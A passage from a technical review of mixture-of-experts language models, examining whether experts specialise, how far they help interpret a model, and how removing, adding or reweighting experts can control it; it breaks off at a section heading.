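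Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialisation separately, with metrics that are zero for a perfect division. One collapse metric, 1 − R × (the smallest average gate weight of any expert), where R is the number of experts, measures how underused the least used expert is. Another averages the underuse over all experts. Inverse mutual information is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between expert and rule. An alignment metric measures how far the gate weights are from the nearest one-to-one assignment of experts to rules. An adaptation metric measures whether the experts' shares change to match the rules' frequencies when some rules become more common than others.

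With four rules and four experts, two of the metrics take these values:

| What the gate does | Collapse of the least used expert | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each rule its own expert | 0 | 0 |
| Gives all experts equal weight on every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Gives two rules to one expert and leaves another unused | 1 | 0.25 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules. The hand-assigned gate did best in most comparisons and learned faster. The free gate usually beat the single network, often by a small margin, but with few rules the single network sometimes did as well or better. The learned gates separated the rules better than random gate weights would, but far from perfectly, and they underused some experts. Both problems grew with the number of rules. The rule-only gate did slightly better than the free gate but still had both problems.

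The rule-only gate had all the information it needed to copy the hand-assigned one, so its shortfall must come from training and not from a limit on what the model can represent. Overfitting cannot explain the shortfall either, because every training step used new data.

These results fit the argument that the blend loss does not favour one expert per rule. In the simplest version, each rule is a point (α, β) in a plane. Three experts whose coefficients form a triangle around all the rules could reproduce every rule by blending, even if there were 32 rules and no expert followed any of them. The experts also receive the rule label, so one expert can learn several rules.

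But the experiment does not show that soft weights are the cause. It included no model trained on the expected loss, which uses the same soft weights, and Mittal and colleagues left learned hard gating to future work. The hand-assigned gate has hard weights, but it is also given the right division from the start, and either could explain its advantage. All models used the same generic training settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. The metrics describe only gate weights, so they measure how distinct the experts' inputs are, not what each expert would do alone.

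### Soft gating in training, hard gating in use

Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a model that compresses a small sketch into 32 numbers, from which experts called decoders reconstruct the sketch. The model blends all the decoders' reconstructions during training, but in use it runs only the decoder with the highest gate score for each input.

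This switch could make the output much worse after training on the plain blend loss, because errors that cancel in the blend would reappear. Nikolic and colleagues guarded against this by penalising the entropy of the gate weights for each sketch, which favours a single decoder. A second penalty favoured even use of the decoders.

The sketches showed faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The gate's division of the sketches was strongly related to these categories but did not always match them. For example, some cats that looked like faces went to the decoder for faces. Separate decoders handled horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils when 23 decoders were active. The best models had about seven decoders and an average error near 15.7, compared with 16.6 for five decoders that each handled one category.

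Assigning examples to experts by label therefore worked better than leaving the division to the gate in the experiment of Mittal and colleagues, but worse here. This is probably because their rule labels described exactly how the data arose, while the label "cat" gives little information about the lines in a particular sketch. A gate that ignores human categories may still have found a useful division. Dividing the data did help, since one decoder trained on all five categories had an error of 24.0, while the same network trained on the same number of sketches from a single category averaged 18.4.

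Nikolic and colleagues also report that a simple classifier could predict the chosen decoder from the 32 numbers with 93.4% accuracy, but the category with 85.1%. They take this as a sign that the gate found more natural groups than the categories. This is weak evidence, because the gate had used those same 32 numbers to choose the decoder. About half of the available decoders stayed inactive, despite the penalty for uneven use.

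The reconstructions show that experts trained with soft weights can learn to work alone. However, the penalty pushed those weights close to hard choices, and Nikolic and colleagues did not run a comparison without it. They also did not test whether a different decoder could have reconstructed the same sketches equally well.

### What vision experts respond to

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, compared the images that a gate sends to each expert with the images that expert responds to most strongly. They trained image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which were active for each image. The networks learned from 100,000 unlabelled photographs to match two altered versions of the same photograph, so the training objective contained no object categories.

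The gate appeared to divide the photographs by subject. Most experts received mainly living things or mainly objects, and the images the gate scored highest for an expert often showed the same kind of thing, such as trucks or birds. Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the gate, passed every image through every expert and measured the size of the output. On test photographs from the training collection, one expert seemed to respond most strongly to deer. On a much broader collection covering 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer photographs also had.

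For a more systematic comparison, they used 66 properties derived from about 4.7 million human judgements of which objects are alike. These are the three properties that best predicted a high gate score and a strong output in a network with four experts:

| Expert | High gate score | Strong output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furnishings, electronics, metallic | Electronics, black, transport |
| 2 | Animals, powdery or earthy, food | Fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals |
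| 3 | Furnishings, transport, electronics | Transport, long and thin, electronics |
| 4 | Animals, food, body parts | Animals, body parts, flying or sky |

In Tangtartharakul and Storrs's table, half of the properties that predict a strong output from an expert also predict a high gate score for that expert. This suggests that the gate's choices are a partial guide to what experts encode, a milder conclusion than the paper's own, which is that they systematically misrepresent it. The 66 properties also explained only about 13% to 20% of the variation in output strength, compared with 42% to 54% of the variation in gate scores, so most of what makes these experts respond strongly is still unexplained.

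The experts had distinct preferences, but a simple classifier could tell categories apart about equally well from any expert's output. The distinction between living things and objects was the clearest in every expert, and it appeared again when Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained ten networks from different random starts.

Passing every image through an expert reveals responses that may never affect the model, because in normal use the gate sends many of those images to other experts. A large output also may not be useful. Showing which of these responses matter would require an ablation.

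### Which tokens language-model experts receive

Early reports on what experts in language models specialise in seemed to contradict one another. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), the 2024 papers on Mixtral and OpenMoE found experts that responded mainly to particular tokens or to syntax, while the papers on DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE reported experts for broad domains such as biology or computer code.

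Herbst and colleagues used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which they were most active, and tested the descriptions on new texts. They concluded that experts often handle narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. This could explain the disagreement, since such an expert would look like a LaTeX specialist to someone counting how often the gate selects it in different kinds of text, but like a punctuation specialist to someone listing its tokens.

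Herbst and colleagues identified the texts on which an expert was active by measuring the expert's effect on the model's running representation. They did not rely on the gate weight, because an expert that the gate selects may still output almost nothing.

*The Illusion of Specialization* challenges the idea of domain experts more directly. In it, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, into nine subject areas and averaged the gate weights for each area in three models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then looked for a "standing committee", a few experts that rank near the top in almost every area.

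Every layer had such a committee, with one to five members. The sets of top experts for two areas overlapped by about 87% on average (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either). The committee had more than half the gate weight in 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 mixture layers, in 5 of Qwen3's 48 and in none of OLMoE's 16, where its share ranged from 14.5% to 44.0%. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the committees consistently capture most of the gate weight.

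The overlap may also depend on Wang and colleagues' default of reading the gate only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice prompt, this token is often a fixed cue, such as the colon after "Answer", whatever the subject. Experts that handle this token in both physics and law questions don't necessarily handle the content of either subject. Reading only the last token also explains how a few experts can dominate in models trained with load balancing, which evens out expert use across all tokens, not specifically across the last tokens of exam questions.

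Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the committees for web text have 28 members in total, and only eight of these also belong to the MMLU committee of the same layer. This overlap is larger than chance would produce, but far too small to show a fixed core that handles every kind of text. Membership also depends on how many experts the layer selects. When Wang and colleagues reduced this number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

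*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) examines Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Wang and colleagues studied. It reports that the top experts for two languages overlap by 60%, while those for a language and a task such as mathematics overlap by only 19%. Wang and colleagues had found an 87% overlap between subject areas. The results are compatible because academic questions in the same format resemble one another far more than ordinary text in a given language resembles a mathematics problem.

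### Removing groups of experts

Salomone and colleagues also tested what experts do, using Cohere's Command A+. The model has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which eight run for each token along with a shared one. They chose six families of 16 experts, each of which the gate selected unusually often for one category: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code or general reasoning. Before removing any experts, they recorded which ability they expected the removal of each family to affect.

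They then blocked one family at a time, so the gate had to choose other experts. A family counted as a separate module if removing it damaged its own category more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged each related category at most a third as much as its own. They measured damage as the rise in loss per token, in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A rise of 0.1 nats increases perplexity by about 11%.

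| Family removed | Rise on its own category | Upper range for random experts | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |

Removing the Arabic family raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. The Spanish and mathematics families also met both conditions, but only the Arabic family still did when Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty. Removing the general reasoning family did no more damage than removing random experts.

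Whether some families appeared specialised depended on the measure. Removing the code family greatly increased the loss on the text of programming problems but did not change the score on 60 such problems. Removing the mathematics family seemed to have a selective effect when measured by the likelihood of correct solutions, but it cut accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a general one. These tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively, so the 16-point drop amounts to four questions.

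Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages are easier to separate than abilities. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning may share much of their computation. This is more a plausible guess than a finding, because there was only one clear module among the six families.

The design may also have hidden some specialisation. The paper appears to define a family as 16 expert numbers and to block the experts with those numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next. A family chosen separately for each layer might be more selective.

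### Removing single experts

Developers who want a smaller model often remove the experts that the gate uses least. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four such statistics identify the experts that matter in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The statistics were how often the gate selects an expert, the expert's average gate weight when selected, the size of its output and how much its output varies.

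Engmann and colleagues measured how the loss for a token changed when they set the output of one of its selected experts to zero. For 200 tokens at each of five layers per model, they compared removing the selected expert that ranked highest on a statistic with removing the one that ranked lowest. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the higher-ranked expert should do more harm. They found no reliable difference in 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The gate weight for the token itself was informative only in OLMoE's last layer, and the effect was small.

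They also removed several of OLMoE's eight selected experts at once, starting with those with the highest gate weights. In the layers they tested in the first two thirds of the network, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431.

Engmann and colleagues attribute the small losses in earlier layers to redundancy among the experts. A small effect was also likely because they removed experts for one token in one layer. The running representation bypasses the layer, so most of the information reached the next layer anyway. Small losses may also add up over many layers, which would fit the lower mathematics score that Zhao and colleagues found when OLMoE used fewer experts throughout the network.

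*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a similar result for particular concepts, such as religion and clock times. In one layer, it removed an expert that the gate had selected for the concept and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert not linked to the concept. With 64 prompts per concept, removing the selected expert caused no reliable extra loss. For clock times, the test had little room to show a difference because the model gave suitable tokens a probability of 99.98% before the removal. The paper suggests that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

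Other ablations did far more damage. Wang and colleagues blocked the standing committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. In one of these layers, the committee has only one member. But the model also stopped answering more than a third of the questions, and it got at most 19% of the rest right, which is worse than guessing among four options. The ablation therefore seems to have disrupted how the model gives an answer, so the drop is weak evidence of lost knowledge. The researchers did not remove random experts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

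*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for experts that hold a single fact, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. With the experts located for each question removed, the model GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, but it could still answer the rest in at least one. Removing experts located for a different question did only slightly more harm than removing random ones, so the method rarely picked experts that every question needs.

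The size of the experts may also matter. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with an unusual gate and hundreds of experts per layer. For a prompt about a patient with a serious diagnosis, zeroing one expert in one layer reduced the probability of the word "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. A single expert can therefore have a clear effect on a prediction, although this was a favourable case, because the experiment removed the expert with the highest gate weight for the prompt.

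A function can also be spread over parts of many experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the hidden units inside the experts by their importance for each domain, then removed the top 10% in every layer. All six models tested solved at most 0.4% of the problems in two programming tests without the units for code, and at most 1.06% of a set of school problems without the units for mathematics. Removing the same number of unimportant units changed these scores by less than five percentage points. The paper tested each model only on the domain whose units had been removed, so the results show that the units are necessary for that domain but not whether they also serve others.

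## What separate experts offer for understanding a model

To explain a network with billions of parameters, a researcher has to divide it into parts. A mixture of experts already has parts, and the argument for using them rests on three premises:

1. Each function of the model lies in one expert.
2. The gate shows when the model uses that function.
3. A researcher can study the expert without the rest of the model.

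If all three are true, a description of each expert and a record of the gate's choices would together explain what the model does.

### What the premises require

Whether these premises hold depends on how the model is trained. A function tends to stay in one expert if the loss measures each expert's error separately. The record of the gate's choices is informative if the gate selects an expert for only one function and that expert then contributes to the output. A researcher can study an expert alone only if its output makes sense without the others. Top-k layers blend the selected experts' outputs before the error is computed, so their training doesn't require any of these conditions.

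An expert can seem to satisfy all three premises and still fail. In this invented example, a layer should output 10 on chemistry texts. Expert A runs on all scientific texts. After multiplication by its gate weight, its contribution is right on physics and biology but 14 on chemistry. Expert B runs only on chemistry texts and always contributes −4, so the two add up to the correct 10.

B contains no knowledge of chemistry, although a researcher reading the gate's record would call it the chemistry expert. It always outputs the same number, which cancels A's overshoot of 4. Ablation would still support the label, because removing B makes every chemistry answer wrong by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. If further training corrected A, B would make the answers worse. The gate shows when B runs, but A and B produce the chemistry answers together, so a description of B alone can't explain them.

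### Superposition

After finding the right expert, a researcher still has to work out what its hidden units, or neurons, do. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a city name". Features in superposition share neurons, so they can interfere with one another when they occur together. This works if each feature is rare and the network can tolerate some interference.

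Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store four features, A, B, C and D, each either present (1) or absent (0). The first neuron holds A − B and the second holds C − D. A positive value in the first neuron means that A is present, and a negative value means that B is. If both are present, the neuron holds 0, just as it does when neither is. But if A and B each occur independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 1 in 10,000. The layer stores twice as many features as it has neurons, but neither neuron has a single meaning.

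Now suppose the layer has two experts with two neurons each, and the gate runs one expert per input. The layer still computes with two neurons per input but stores four. If the gate sends inputs with A or C to one expert and inputs with B or D to the other, every feature can have its own neuron. This is the main reason to expect less superposition in sparse models. However, an input that contains both A and D reaches only one of the two experts with neurons for its features.

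With eight features instead of four, each expert would have to store four features in two neurons, so superposition would still occur inside the experts. It would also remain if the designer split the original two neurons between the experts. In this example, the gain comes from the extra neurons, which the gate lets the model use with little extra computation.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that a similar compression is possible with features learned from real text. A dense layer of 1,024 neurons, trained to copy a sparse layer of 8,192, did so with a normalised error of only 0.078. The dense layer has an eighth as many neurons, so it cannot have a separate neuron for each one in the sparse layer.

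Reducing superposition does not guarantee readable neurons. Two features can be perfectly separable even if each affects the same two neurons, for example when one feature raises both and the other raises the first and lowers the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. It adds that nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model.

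### Experiments with small mixtures

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether mixtures use less superposition than dense models. Their models compressed 100 independent features, most of them zero on any one input, into a few hidden dimensions and then reconstructed them. A dense model had 20 hidden dimensions. Three mixtures divided the same total among 4 experts (1 active), 10 experts (2 active) or 20 experts (5 active).

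The measure was the number of features per hidden dimension, so a value above one indicates superposition. The dense model had the highest value. Values fell as the number of experts grew, and the mixtures tended to stay near one. But the dense model reconstructed the input better at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08 in the loss, because superposition let it represent more features. This gap narrowed with more experts. The mixtures therefore sacrificed some performance, although the abstract suggests that mixtures may be more interpretable without doing so. The mixtures also used only four or five dimensions per input, compared with 20 in the dense model, so the comparison is equal in storage but not in computation.

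There is a problem with the measure as well. For mixtures it is

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖² / m,

where Wᵉ contains the weights of expert e, m is its number of dimensions and pₑ is its average gate weight. These gate weights already sum to one, so dividing by k lowers the result for mixtures with more active experts, even if each expert stores its features just as densely. The four-expert mixture has only one active expert and avoids this problem, so its lower value is the best evidence that superposition decreased.

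Some superposition moved inside the experts. In a smaller test with 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented ten of them, and a mixture of three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Features in the mixture still interfered, but only with others in the same expert. In another test, with 100 mixtures of ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of interference and 387 had exactly one.

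Chaudhari and colleagues also checked how well the gate's choices reveal an expert's features. The experts with one clean feature handled 9.6% of inputs on average. They handled 67% of inputs in which their feature was the only one present, but only 18% of those in which it was one of several. The gate's choices are therefore a much poorer guide for inputs with several features, and language is probably closer to that case. Chaudhari and colleagues are unsure whether their results carry over to large models.

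### Monet and its 262,144 experts

Some designers try to make experts readable by using far more of them. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, argue that a model with few experts forces each one to cover unrelated concepts. Their Monet models have 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many complete experts would take too much memory, so one version builds each expert from a lower and an upper half:

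Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ.

Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the lower half, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to the upper half, and σ is a nonlinear function. With 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. A second version splits the experts into left and right halves.

The layer builds its 262,144 experts from only 1,024 separately stored halves, which saves memory but weakens the premise that a researcher can study each expert alone. Every expert shares one half with 511 others and its other half with another 511, so training that changes one expert also changes 1,022 more.

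To measure the loss in performance, Park and colleagues trained slightly smaller dense models on the same 100 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks with no examples in the prompt, the better Monet version averaged 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1% at three sizes, compared with 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0% for the dense models. With five examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size was 1.7 points.

Apart from tests that remove experts, the evidence for readability consists of examples. Park and colleagues list the tokens for which the gate weighted an expert most heavily, and some lists are convincing, such as one for U.S. states. They also present two experts that respond to "Bay", one in place names such as "Bay Area" and one in words such as "Bayesian". But seven of the ten tokens listed for the place-name expert are "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities, so the label "Bay Areas" fits only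 three.

Park and colleagues also had a Monet model describe its own experts. For an expert whose listed tokens all came from the word "cartilage", the model described protective membranes and the outer layer of cells. These are related to cartilage, but a reader could not work out the word from them.

### MoE-X and the chess test

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, scored readability against known facts. They trained small language models on transcripts of chess games, where the board position provides a list of properties that a model might represent. For each property, the coverage score takes the hidden unit that detects it best and records that unit's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. A second score measures how well the position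 can be reconstructed from the units.

Their own design, MoE-X, changes an ordinary sparse layer in two ways. The experts use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, so that fewer hidden units are active. The gate estimates from each expert's weights how many of its units an input would activate, then selects the experts with the fewest. These are some of the results:

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
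|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, lower and upper halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

An ordinary sparse model was more readable than the dense one by both scores, and its loss was no higher. Monet, despite its many experts, was less readable than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the way Monet combines gate scores prevents its experts from working independently.

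The models had equal numbers of active parameters but different numbers of hidden units. Switch and MoE-X each had eight experts of 2,048 units, or 16,384 in total, while the dense model had 4,096. The coverage score uses the best unit for each property, so it favours models with more units. In a preliminary test, a dense model with 8,192 units reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table, but it needed about twice the computation in the layers containing those units. This fits the invented example, in which extra neurons mattered more than the division into experts.

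Most of MoE-X's improvement over Switch came from ReLU. Adding only ReLU raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, while adding only the new gate raised it to 0.740. ReLU reduced the average number of active units from about 4,091 to 166. Ordinary experts therefore have many units active at once, which allows a lot of superposition. However, ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so it seems to help only when combined with experts.

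Yang and colleagues also trained the designs on ordinary text. On one test collection, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 22.83 for a dense model and 18.36 for Switch. The medium MoE-X had 14.78, compared with 17.19 for the dense model and 15.43 for Switch. MoE-X therefore predicted the text better than the dense models at both sizes, although it used more active parameters (180 million against 124 million in the small version). The readability scores all apply to single hidden units, so they do not show that a whole expert has one function.

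### Testing single neurons in large models

Herbst and colleagues compared six existing mixture models with six dense ones, using 58 concepts such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and function calls. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the values of 1 to 64 hidden units. If one unit is enough, the model has a neuron for that concept. Experts often came close to their best score with a single unit, while dense models needed more. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, did better than a related dense model with seven billion, and mixture models that ran a smaller share of their experts scored higher.

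Herbst and colleagues' design favours mixtures. For each concept, they kept the result from the best layer and, in mixtures, the best expert. That gave them 6,144 experts to choose from in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 32 layers in a 32-layer dense model, though each dense layer has more units than an expert.

The classifiers for an expert also received only tokens that the gate had sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the samples before this routing, not after it. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a classifier that always predicts "verb" has an F1 score of about 0.97 without using any neuron. Both effects tend to grow as the gate becomes more selective, so they could explain part of the reported trend.

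### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions, or labels, of whole experts in three mixture models. For each expert, they took the 40 short passages in two million tokens on which it made its largest contributions. The language model saw 20 of these when it wrote the label. In another run, it used the label to tell ten of the remaining passages from ten on which other experts were active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Some were very narrow, such as one for Iranian administrative geography.

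If tokens were spread evenly, each OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the two million. The labels describe only the 40 passages with the strongest contributions, so a high score is weak evidence of what an expert does the rest of the time. The test also had no dense baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the strongest examples for random directions in a network look coherent about as often as those for trained neurons, so a comparison with random directions would have been useful.

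The failures show that a label chosen after seeing the examples can be misleading. One expert was labelled "achievement and overcoming verbs" because a few of its passages contained words such as "defeat" and "prevail". It also responded before ordinary verbs, and the label identified only one in ten of its passages. Tangtartharakul and Storrs avoided a similar mistake with their apparent deer expert by testing it on a wider range of images.

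A better test is to use the labels to predict how experts will behave on new prompts. Herbst and colleagues used the labels to write 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. For example, they predicted that in "the elephant in the room", an expert would run on the second "the" and raise the probability of "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert with a positive contribution would be among the eight largest.

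On control prompts, which were written for other experts, the gate left the expert unselected in 80% of cases. Choosing eight of the 64 experts at random would leave it unselected in 87.5%, so these prompts don't show that the gate is selective. The evidence for the labels comes from how consistently the gate selected the experts on their own prompts. It supports the labels as descriptions of when experts run more than of what they compute.

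### Several unrelated topics per expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that superposition also applies to whole experts. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They argue that these topics will often be unrelated, because unrelated topics rarely occur together and so interfere little when they share an expert. They also point to load balancing within small batches, which Qiu and colleagues showed works against specialisation by subject. The invented example suggests an opposing pressure, because features that occur together benefit from sharing an expert when few experts can run.

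To measure this, Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one coherent topic, its features would all fall into one group. On average, 20 random features would fall into 16.6 groups. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, about a third of the way from random to fully coherent.

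The high scores of Herbst and colleagues seem to conflict with this because the methods measure different things. An expert's strongest passages may have much in common even if the gate also selects it for many other reasons. An expert without a single topic can still have a useful description. Lasy and colleagues wrote explanations that combine several features, and another language model used them to predict when the gate would select an expert. These explanations scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, where explanations based on the tokens an expert receives scored 0.30.

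### Functions spread across layers

Even a perfectly labelled expert covers only one step of the computation. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) conclude in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that researchers should study the sequence of experts a token passes through instead of single experts. They recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens that took the same path often had the same meaning in different languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

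A path combines nine choices, so it is more specific than any one of them. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so studying paths loses one advantage of studying experts, their manageable number. A path also includes only one of the four experts that the model runs in each layer. And we can know which tokens share a path without knowing what the experts on it compute.

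Ye and colleagues also found a limit to what the gate's record can show. The gate's matrix cancels out some of the information in the running representation, so that information cannot affect the gate's scores. In the middle layers of six models, the canceled part held most of the information about a token's language, identity and position. The selected expert still receives this information, so it may process two tokens differently even if the gate scores them identically.

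This is one form of a wider objection about shared representations. The running representation also includes outputs from parts of the network outside the experts. A complete explanation has to cover those parts too, and the gates don't record them.

### Decomposing a dense model instead

A researcher can also divide a dense model into features after training. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps:

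z = TopK(A(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b.

Here x is the model's internal activity at one point, and z is a longer list of features in which TopK keeps only the few largest values. Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the constants b and c so that the reconstruction x̂ matches x. The features can be much narrower than an expert, and the method doesn't require retraining the original model.

The reconstruction is imperfect, however. When Yang and colleagues ran a small dense model on reconstructed activity, its perplexity rose from 22.83 to 31.60. In tests by Park and colleagues, a similar replacement reduced Gemma 2's average benchmark score from 57.1% to 47.3%, or to 33.7% when it replaced the main running representation. A researcher can avoid these losses by using the autoencoder only to read the model's activity, but the explanation then omits whatever the reconstruction misses. *The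 Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that these methods also leave the superposition in the original model.

Researchers can combine the two approaches, as Lasy and colleagues do when they explain a gate's choices with features from an autoencoder. Experts are parts that the model actually runs, so using them involves no reconstruction error, and the gate's choices already show which experts each token used. If the gate selects eight of 64 experts for a token, the other 56 add nothing to the layer's output for that token, so a researcher can rule them out without interpreting them.

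## What separate experts offer for controlling a model

A developer can control part of a model without understanding how it works. To withhold knowledge of virology, for example, the developer has to know which experts hold that knowledge and whether other abilities depend on them, but not how those experts compute their outputs. The model also has to keep working after the change, which depends largely on how it was trained.

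### Four operations

For a given input, let qᵢ be the gate weight of expert i, oᵢ its output and y the blended output. After each operation, the layer rescales the gate weights to sum to one again.

| Operation | Effect on the layer's output | When it changes only one function |
|---|---|---|
| Remove expert i | y becomes (y − qᵢoᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ) | Expert i has almost no weight on inputs for other functions, and no other part of the model performs its function |
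| Add an expert with weight q and output o | y becomes (1 − q)y + qo | q is near zero on inputs for other functions, and the existing parameters stay fixed |
| Limit who may use expert i | Removal for some users, no change for others | The condition for removal holds for every set of experts that a user can receive |
| Multiply qᵢ by c at run time | y becomes (y + (c − 1)qᵢoᵢ) / (1 + (c − 1)qᵢ) | Expert i has almost no weight on inputs for other functions, and the blend at the new weight is still a usable answer |

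Setting c to 0 in the last row gives the formula for removing an expert. The formulas assume that the group of active experts otherwise stays the same. But in a top-k layer, the next-ranked expert replaces the removed one, which changes the output further.

Limiting access is the most demanding operation because every combination of experts has to work, and four experts that a provider can switch on or off allow 16 combinations. It also restricts an ability only while the provider runs the model. Anyone who has the parameters can switch an expert back on, so a developer has to delete the expert before publishing the model.

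### Removal after blended training

Training on the blend loss can leave two equally weighted experts that output 6 and 14 when the target is 10. Removing the second expert changes the answer from 10 to 6, and removing the first changes it to 14. The two experts' errors had cancelled each other, so neither expert held a separable part of the ability.

Changing a weight causes the same problem. Tripling the second expert's weight changes the answer to 12, and any value of c other than 1 makes it wrong.

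Training on the expected loss could lead both experts to output 10. Removing either one would then leave the answer at 10, which helps a developer who wants to save memory but not one who wants to remove the ability. To remove the ability along with an expert, the developer needs another way to control which expert learns it.

### Experts assigned to known data

A developer can decide before training which experts handle which text. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. Every layer had one expert per source. During training, each document went only to the experts for its source, so the model never blended experts.

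For the removal test, they switched off one source's experts in a model with 512 million parameters in total. They compared its perplexity on that source with the perplexity of a model trained without the source:

| Source | All experts | Source's experts removed | Trained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
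| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removal produced about five sixths of the increase that leaving out the data would have. The comparison covers only the removed source, so it does not measure harm elsewhere. It also does not include any attempt to retrain the ability.

With the same model design, Gururangan and colleagues could set the weights at run time. A new text may have no source label, so they used Bayes' rule to weight each expert, multiplying its prior weight by the probability it assigned to the preceding words. If two experts start with equal weights and one assigns those words four times the probability, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. These weights are like the responsibilities of 1991, but use the words already read in place of the desired output. Blending experts can be useful even when they were trained separately.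 On eight new sources, the largest model had a perplexity of 21.1 with the best single expert for each source, 20.1 with a plain average and 17.0 with weights based partly on a sample of the source.

Adding an expert meant copying the closest existing one and training only the copy on the new source. Eight such additions reduced the largest model's perplexity on the new sources from 17.0 to 12.5 and left its perplexity on the original eight sources at 13.4.

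Gururangan and colleagues do not guarantee that removing an expert from DEMix removes everything the model learned from that expert's source. Text from all eight sources also trains the attention layers, which are outside the experts and pass information between tokens.

### Freezing the shared layers

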